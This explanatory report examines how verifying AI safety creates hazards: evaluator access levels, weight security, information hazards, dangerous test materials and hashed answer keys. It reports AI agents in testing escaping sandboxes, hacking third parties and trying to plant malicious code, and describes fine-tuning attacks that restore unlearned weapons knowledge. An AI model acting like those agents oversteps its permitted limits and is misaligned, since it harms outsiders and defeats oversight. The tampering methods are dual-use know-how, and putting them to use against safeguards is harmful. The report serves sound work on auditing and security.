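# When verifying an AI system's safety creates new hazards

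## How a safety check can cause harm

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) a hacking puzzle to solve on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went outside the puzzle and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, at worst by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, but the agents could reach real targets only because the testers had given them internet access.

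AISI was doing verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a claim about an AI system's safety is true. Verification is meant to reduce danger, but it can also create it, because a useful test brings people, software and sometimes the outside world into close contact with a model that may be dangerous.

### Who checks, and with what access

Developers test their own models, and increasingly they also bring in independent external evaluators. Some are government institutes, such as AISI, and others are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. The US government plays a small part. Its division for assessing new AI systems has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House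 finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but released neither the document nor its metrics. Much outside testing therefore depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, choose who reviews them (Reuters, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* against simply taking a developer's word, because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. Readers can rarely tell from what a developer publishes exactly how a test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Users, insurers and governments live with the consequences and have little means of contesting them. Many of the details that bear on safety are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret, so Brundage and colleagues do not want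 everything published. They propose giving auditors deep, secure access and having them publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because of concerns about trade secrets and privacy, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The paper gives an example of how this resistance can limit an investigation. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, three researchers carried out the only external inquiry over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

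How much an evaluator can find out about a model depends on how much of it the evaluator can access. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Black-box access means only sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next fragment of text. White-box access lets the evaluator retrain the model and read its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (how far the output would shift if each weight changed slightly). An evaluator can have white-box access with or without holding the weights. The boundaries between these categories vary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability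 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which sorts evaluators' access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, counts some retraining and a limited view of activations as grey-box.

The main argument for going deeper than black-box testing is that it can produce false negatives, where a test misses a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators can try only a small fraction of the inputs a model might receive. Charnock and colleagues also point out that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

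A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm. The safeguards that limit what a deployed model will do (refusal training, filters and monitoring) interfere with this test because a refusal can look like inability. Evaluators therefore work with the filters off, as AISI did, or ask for a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. This measures the model's capabilities more accurately, but it also gives evaluators access to the model in its least restrained form, which a malicious evaluator could use to mount a cyberattack.

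### Five routes to harm

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) provides terms for much of what can go wrong in a safety check. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. These hazards take several forms. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because knowing that something is possible can be enough for a capable person to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public, because an adversary must search through a huge number of ways to do harm, and any pointer shortens the search. Bostrom catalogued these harms but left open how common or serious they are, so the categories alone do not justify secrecy.

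Giving evaluators access to a model can expose its weights to theft. Each additional account, machine or person that can reach the weights gives a thief another target, and a thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy. Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator is unlikely to leak the weights, and the risk depends heavily on how the developer grants access. If evaluators work through an interface, the weights can stay on the developer's servers.

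Test materials can contain dangerous knowledge. To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, an evaluator needs hard questions in that field and, usually, correct answers. A collection of these is a data hazard even if no model ever sees it. Transcripts can also be hazardous, since a model's good answers may include details about specific pathogens or a working way around a safeguard.

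A capable model may act on the world while the test is running. Even if no information leaks, its actions can harm people who have never heard of the evaluator. AISI's case was not the only one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that systems of theirs had hacked third parties during testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*).

Someone with internal access can learn how to copy or alter a model without taking the weights file. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from output probabilities alone. Activations and gradients make it even easier to reconstruct internal parameters, and an evaluator who has retrained a model to drop its refusals knows how to do it again. Black-box access carries some of this risk too. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which people used an ordinary interface to extract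 training data or to train a cheaper imitation on a model's answers. But every paying customer of a released model also has that interface, so an audit is responsible only for the harm that the evaluator's access adds.

Finally, attackers can learn from published findings. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards helps the developer fix them, but until that happens, anyone else can use the report to repeat the attack. Bostrom made the general point that the better defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Keeping findings secret doesn't always work, because a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea shows others that it is valuable.

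Bostrom's scheme also separates two losses that people often conflate in disputes over access. An enemy hazard arises when a hostile party obtains a developer's information and becomes more dangerous, while an intellectual property hazard arises when a rival firm obtains it and becomes more competitive. Both give a company reason to refuse an evaluator, but only the enemy hazard is clearly a public concern. The two are hard to separate in practice. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

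### When deeper access pays

Deeper access buys a better chance of catching a flaw, at the price of a greater chance of a leak. On the simplest reckoning it is worth having when

p × Δs × L > Δh × H

where p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, Δs the added chance of finding the flaw that deeper access brings, L the loss averted by finding it, Δh the added chance of a leak, and H the loss from that leak. The left side is the expected benefit and the right side the expected cost.

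Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.05, Δs = 0.3, and L and H both equal 100, in any unit of loss. The benefit is then 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5. If deeper access raises the chance of a leak by 1 percentage point (Δh = 0.01), the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the access is worthwhile. At 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 2, which exceeds the benefit. The benefit and the expected loss are equal at Δh = 0.015.

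Nobody can estimate the chance of a leak that precisely. Evaluators seldom get more than black-box access, so there are few deep audits from which to count leaks. The value of p is no easier to estimate, and lowering it from 0.05 to 0.03 in the same example reduces the benefit to 0.9, which is less than even the smaller risk. The inequality is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about than for resolving the disagreement.

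Experiments can at least estimate Δs. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the networks' size, how much of the target model they could see and how many queries they could make. For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and more computing power helped more than a deeper view. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response, the deeper view was decisive. For spotting lies by a language model, most of the improvement came from the first step into its hidden layers. These are laboratory tasks, two of the three on very small models, and the results may not carry over to tests for weapons-related ability. Still, they are a reason not to grant or refuse deep access wholesale. Where Δs is close to zero, a company can keep its model's internals private and offer more queries instead, with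 little loss to the audit.

The formula also has only one leak term, although an audit may run several of the five risks at once, each with its own probability and loss. It assumes that any flaw found gets fixed, and it adds up losses as though one party bore them all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer would bear 20 of the 100 lost to a missed flaw but 80 of the 100 lost to a leak. At Δh = 0.01, its own expected benefit is 0.3 and its own expected loss is 0.8, so it refuses an audit that would lower expected losses overall. Conversely, a developer and an evaluator may accept a risk that falls mostly on strangers. For example, the software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no say in whether the test should be online.

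### The precedent from arms control

States negotiating limits on weapons faced the same problem long before AI developers did. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments keep paying for arms races when an agreed limit would leave both sides richer. They argue that fear of cheating is only part of the answer, since a state can let inspectors in to prove that it is complying. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

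Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. To deter cheating, the chance that monitoring detects it must reach some minimum, which they call the transparency requirement. Raising that chance takes more openness, which also gives the monitoring state more military knowledge. Above some maximum, that state would do better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the deal. They call this limit the security requirement. If spying from outside cannot reach the minimum, a deal with inspections is possible only when the minimum is below the maximum. The minimum is higher for weapons that are small, quick to make or easy to pass off as civilian goods. The maximum is lower when other secrets are kept at the same sites. When inspection reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible in the model, and monitoring never has to be perfect.

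Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is their bleakest case. The office that had concealed its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so any inspection thorough enough to rule out hidden weapons would also have exposed his security arrangements, at a time when the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded a country that had suspended its programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside. They never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

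Redesigning an inspection can help the same two parties move from deadlock to agreement. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check compliance with a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive but limited inspections. These included a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

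An AI model looks like a hard case on both counts. Its weights are a file that is easy to copy, and outsiders can't easily tell how many copies exist. The activations that might reveal a hidden flaw also give clues to how the developer built the model. But Coe and Vaynman's inspector works for a potential enemy, while an AI evaluator usually has no wish to harm the company. The companies worry instead that evaluators on their premises could carry secrets to rivals, according to Reuters, and one measure under discussion would bar those evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. For arms control, Coe and Vaynman suggest, among other remedies, a neutral third party who reports only whether a state is complying. This works only while both sides trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep spies out, and the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection body in Iraq.

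## External evaluators and the security of model weights

Deeper access can reveal behaviour that a model's ordinary interface hides, but it also gives thieves more ways to reach the model.

### What black-box tests miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case for giving evaluators more than black-box access, which lets them only submit inputs and see outputs. Evaluators can try so few of the possible inputs that they have to pick the prompts they think relevant, which biases the result. They also cannot study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. A black-box test can also prove only that a failure exists, by finding an input that triggers it.

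Each further kind of access gives the evaluator new methods. With output probabilities, an evaluator can see whether a change to a prompt has made a harmful answer more likely, even if the model still refuses. Gradients make the search for such changes much more efficient because they directly indicate which ones to try. Activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent. If an evaluator suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics, prompts can only turn up examples. Finding that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this than failing to find an example. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's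 own test results, which help an evaluator decide where to look.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The two papers are compatible because black-box testing suits questions about how a product treats its customers, while deeper access suits questions about what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

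Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how much evaluators can learn from deeper access to a model. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to erase chosen knowledge, to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The knowledge in this case was biology with potential for misuse. They saved eight versions for each method and added one that another team had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights.

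The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice biology test correctly. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. Against six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. One method mostly resisted fine-tuning, but it impaired the models' ability to write fluently.

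Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering can help evaluators anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. AISI staff then ran a private attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. All of these models derive from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since combined many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which also measures how useful a model remains after tampering.

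Testing a closed model by fine-tuning it may overstate the model's danger, because fine-tuning can bring out an ability that no customer could reach with a prompt. But if someone steals the weights, the fine-tuned score becomes the relevant one, because the thief can bring out the same ability with very little work.

### Levels of access and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, how the developer deploys the model, internal test results and safeguards. Time is often the scarcest. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and evaluators with under three weeks can seldom design new tests or rerun failed ones. More of one can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, access to token probabilities gives statistically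 firmer results from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But a backdoor remains very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, each including the one before, and match these levels to standards in the EU Code of Practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
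|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning and the option to turn filters off | System prompt, topics covered in training, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over sampling and the filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
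| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, freer fine-tuning and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), offers developers a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, companies that sign must have qualified outsiders assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or reasonable efforts fail to secure an evaluator. The evaluators must follow strict security rules, and the companies must give them adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

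The Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. It allows three standards: best practice already accepted among developers, the state of the art in research and technology, or something more advanced. The mapping of these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they accept that others may read the Code differently. They also warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply. Tying a minimum to accepted practice has a further weakness, because black-box access remains the accepted practice if no developer gives evaluators more.

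In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 "clearly within reach". They thought it was unlikely to pose significant security risks, and expected that existing technical and legal safeguards could handle any that remained. They knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that white-box access works comes from open models like those Che and colleagues attacked.

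A stolen AL1 evaluator login is much more dangerous than a stolen customer account. AL2 access would also let the thief fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, but that matters less if the thief can already use a version that doesn't refuse.

### Why stolen weights cannot be recalled

A developer can close an evaluator's account, but it cannot delete stolen model weights from a thief's computer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights are so valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, while running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Once the thief has both, the developer can neither see nor stop what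 the thief does with the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND knows of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked and could not be recovered, and cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. Besides hacking, they include bribery, vendors with access to information, and access that the organisation itself has approved. It then defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

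- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, with state backing and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts largely agreed on what the lower levels require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

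The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The sources are anonymous, but the rating is close to Anthropic's stated aim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's security standard, which is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, but only against state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

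A determined state may therefore be able to steal the weights directly from the developer, whatever access evaluators have. Evaluators affect the risk from criminals more, whom SL3 is meant to keep out. If an evaluator holds a copy under weaker protection, criminals have an easier target. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. At SL3, it expects a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself.

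A made-up example shows how quickly copies add risk. Suppose a developer gives the weights to four evaluators, so that five sites hold them, and each site has an independent 2% chance of a breach in any year. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6% a year, compared with 2% if the developer keeps the only copy. The four extra copies add 7.6 percentage points. In the earlier example, deeper access stopped being worthwhile at an added risk of 1.5 points.

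Real sites are neither independent nor equal. If all five run the same faulty software, breaches will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one is lower than 9.6%, though never below 2%. If the sites are independent but one careless evaluator has a 10% risk, that chance rises to about 17%.

### Holding a copy, using the model and knowing about it

The calculation applies only to evaluators who hold a copy of the weights, and most of what evaluators want to do does not require one. People often confuse holding a copy with running computations on weights that stay with the developer, or with knowing facts about the model.

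Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for remote access that lets an evaluator run any white-box method indirectly without being able to copy the weights. In their comparison, it supports every attack, interpretability and fine-tuning method that full white-box access does. This is the strongest reason to think that deep testing and secure weights are compatible, although they acknowledge that designing a flexible and secure enough interface is still a research problem.

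Remote access can also leak information about a model. Casper and colleagues point out that an evaluator could reconstruct unshared weights from some combinations of internal values, and even token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design. Sharing a small subset of the weights, however, would probably be harmless. A rule that only prohibits sharing weights therefore rules out some safe disclosures while still allowing some unsafe ones.

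Remote users can also train an imitation on a model's answers, a process called distillation. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that AI companies based in China are doing this to leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). An evaluator adds little to this risk unless the model is unreleased or the access includes written reasoning that the developer hides from customers. Manipulating a model remotely through prompts may also produce unsafe behaviour for a time, but it does not give anyone a fully unconstrained copy (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026).

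Facts are harder to contain than either weights or accounts. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the know-how behind a model. The staff rules of the evaluator METR (2026) warn that information can leak through calendar entries visible on meeting-room displays, poor soundproofing and bets on public prediction markets. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something can reveal information by elimination. A leaked fact, like a stolen file, cannot be taken back, but the recipient still needs computing power and engineers to turn it into a model. The information that evaluators receive at AL2 and AL3 can leak even if their connection to the model is perfectly secure.

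### What went wrong in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, and limited access to a small number of companies for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access that day and kept using the model regularly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for an outside contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic, and that the group used that person's credentials. Its source said that the group had not used the model for hacking.

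Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. None of these outlets reported that weights were stolen.

The group needed the model's location as well as the credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that they guessed the location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The leaked details helped outsiders run a restricted model without anyone obtaining a copy.

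METR, which tests models for several developers, published an account of two security incidents it had. In one of them, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR (2026) says that the key worked only for public models and that the researcher had no sensitive access. METR's staff were slow to notice because their own tests often produce heavy usage and strange errors, and because the developer had provided the credits free, so there was no bill to limit usage.

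The May incident came closer to sensitive material. METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to leading models. They probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing credentials. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, and a bug made unpublished test data reachable. The database was meant to hold only data about non-sensitive models, but some sensitive model outputs had ended up in it by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug, and it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

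METR does not report a theft of weights in either incident. It sorts its data into four classes by sensitivity, and the two most sensitive cover outputs from private models, keys to non-public models or models without safeguards, and developers' business secrets. The list does not mention weights. A worse breach at METR could have exposed secrets or let an outsider use an unreleased model for a time, but by this account METR held no weights that could be stolen.

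### How likely is a leak?

Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk with tools that other industries already use. These include accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, so a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor.

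The incidents of 2026 count against part of this view. Within about three months, outsiders used a contractor's credentials to reach a restricted model, and the evaluator METR lost a key and left sensitive data exposed. These incidents make it hard to call the loss of credentials unlikely. The METR cases also began with ordinary mistakes, which a confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent. But they support the claim that developers and evaluators can limit the damage. METR had kept sensitive access away from the researcher whose server the attacker found, so the stolen key gave access only to public models. The same precaution failed in May, when someone put sensitive data in the wrong database.

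For the weights themselves, Charnock and colleagues' view still looks reasonable if evaluators work remotely, because an evaluator who never holds the weights cannot lose them. The lack of a known theft is only weak support, since a developer could lose its weights and not know. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them.

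Giving evaluators copies of the weights is much harder to defend than giving them remote access, because it adds the most risk and, according to Casper and colleagues' comparison, allows no test that remote access could not. Remote access to a dangerous model still deserves more caution than the word "unlikely" suggests, because a few days with an unfiltered model may be all a criminal needs to plan a cyberattack.

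This trade-off will get harder as models improve. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for models whose abilities have jumped, and those are also the models most worth stealing. RAND's measures for SL4, the first level meant to stop most state hackers, include "preventing third-party access". A developer that applied this measure strictly would shut evaluators out of the models that most need checking.

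## Tests that require dangerous knowledge

Even if the weights never leave the developer's servers, the test materials can be dangerous, and most stages of a biological or chemical test produce more of them.

### From choosing a threat to publishing a score

A test begins with a threat model, which describes the attacker and the steps towards a weapon that the attacker would find hardest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's leading models, assumes that novices get stuck mainly on laboratory skill. This includes tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. A list of such obstacles is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because an attacker could learn from it what to work on. The evaluator's staff and any outside experts they consult have this list.

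Experts then write the questions and the correct answers. OpenAI built one set of 60 questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It covers all five stages of creating a biological threat and includes answers that only people who have tried the procedures know. One file now contains knowledge that used to be scattered among specialists. More people see the questions when evaluators want a human score for comparison. For example, 12 scientists with doctorates took OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which draws on 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online.

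Evaluators also have to deal with refusals. They usually use a helpful-only model, which the developer holds and the evaluator reaches through an account. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to such a version of Astra. For some tests, OpenAI instead runs the ordinary model and counts every refusal as a correct answer. This gives an upper limit on the model's ability without producing the dangerous text, but the limit becomes less informative as the model refuses more. On the Gryphon questions, Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The experts' consensus score was 80%, so whether Astra beat them depends on the 16 questions it would not fully answer.

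Filters switched off for one purpose can stay off for others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, about 50,000 contractors rated and red-teamed its models without the biological filters. That is far more people than any capability test would need, though this work was not capability testing. A setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging, and many of the vendors who supplied the contractors could not have screened out a malicious applicant. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations. It flagged 1,197, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse.

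The test produces transcripts, which the evaluator keeps and the developer may keep too. Some of OpenAI's external evaluators get "zero-data retention", meaning OpenAI does not store their inputs or the model's outputs (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

Grading can make the transcripts more dangerous. Long answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, need a marking guide that describes a good answer. Grading also picks out the responses that would help an attacker most. In SecureBio's tests, a helpful-only version of Astra produced the first answer to earn full marks on a task about evading a biosecurity control. SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan would work reliably, but whoever stores the results now has a file with the best attempt marked.

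The public usually sees only the score and a description of the method. The score contains little information about weapons, but an attacker can use it to decide which model to try first.

### Harmless stand-ins and filtered questions

The simplest way to reduce the hazard is to test the model on a harmless task that needs similar skills. In OpenAI's newest biology tests, a model predicts how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function, or how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. These materials would give an attacker very little if they leaked. However, a good score is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting the evolution of a bacterial virus is not directly relevant to a threat, and it set its provisional pass marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

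In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to the dangerous knowledge with questions they could still publish. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy contained 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to develop. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) puts the released set at 3,668 questions. Each question covers knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge. The team immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls.

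This filtering created a new hazard, a list of 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues considered too sensitive to release. They kept the list private and used it to check the public set. Two open models scored about the same on the private set as on the public one, both before and after training meant to erase the knowledge. That suggests a filtered set can stand in for a more dangerous one, at least for models of that period. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, but a model could score high and still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

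### Restricted and classified tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, is available to fewer people. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the major laboratories share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no others. OpenAI uses a version with 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full set as 279. On average, 36 virologists scored 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.8%.

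The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material. Restricting the test therefore protects its value at least as much as it protects the public. The case for keeping SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test secret is stronger because that test focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

Governments can write test questions from classified knowledge. If officials who already know the secrets write and grade the test, few new people learn anything dangerous. But to run the test, either the government has to send classified questions to the developer's servers or the developer has to send the model's weights to a government facility, unless special hardware can hide each side's secrets from the other.

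OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had spent more than a year evaluating the company's models for chemical, biological and other dangerous abilities. The UK's AISI received helpful-only versions for its work on biological safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether either body used classified material and gives no results from CAISI's chemical and biological tests, so outsiders have little basis for judging those tests.

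### Answer keys stored as hashes

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with hashed answers. A hash function, which websites also use to store passwords, easily converts any text into a string of characters, but recovering the text from the string is practically impossible. Anyone taking the test would hash their own answer and check whether it matches the published string.

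In a toy version, a club numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and starts a running total at the number of the question. For each letter of the answer, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the letter's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. If question 5 asks which bird appears on the club's badge and the answer is "heron", the first step gives 5 × 31 + 8 = 163, and the last gives 117, which is all the club publishes.

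| Question number | Answer tried | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | heron | 117 |
| 5 | herons | 655 |
| 6 | heron | 413 |
| 8 | yes | 316 |
| 8 | no | 161 |

Adding one letter changes the result completely, so an answer has to match exactly. Starting from the question number is a simple form of "salting". It gives the same answer a different hash under each question, which stops an attacker from preparing one list of hashes for the whole test. Bricman uses the full text of the question as the salt. A real hash is far longer than three digits, so two different answers almost never have the same hash.

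The last two rows show that an attacker can recover an answer by guessing when there are few possibilities. If the published hash for question 8 is 161, an attacker needs to try only "yes" and "no" to learn that the answer is "no". Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Even at that speed, an attacker could recover the key to a test the size of WMDP, with four options per question, in under 12 days on one core or about three hours on 100. A VCT question with ten statements has 1,024 possible answers, and trying them all would take about 17 hours on one core.

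Hashing therefore suits only obscure answers with one exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical. It can't be used to grade a model's explanation of why an experiment failed, and that is the kind of ability OpenAI most wants to measure. An attacker can also use a capable model to reduce the number of guesses needed. If the right answer is among the model's 100 best guesses, the attacker finds it in 100 minutes at most. Bricman replies that such a model already has part of the knowledge, and that the aim is to make an attack take more resources, not to make it impossible. But the questions are public too, and an attacker can learn from them what the experts consider important.

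One part of the proposal is useful even where the hashes are weak. The experts hash their answers before sending them to the organiser, who keeps only questions on which several experts' hashes match. If the answers are hard to guess, the organiser can then check the answer key without ever holding a readable copy.

### The trial with 153 novices

The danger depends on what a person can do with a model's help, which written tests of the model's knowledge don't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. About half were randomly given access to leading models with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks.

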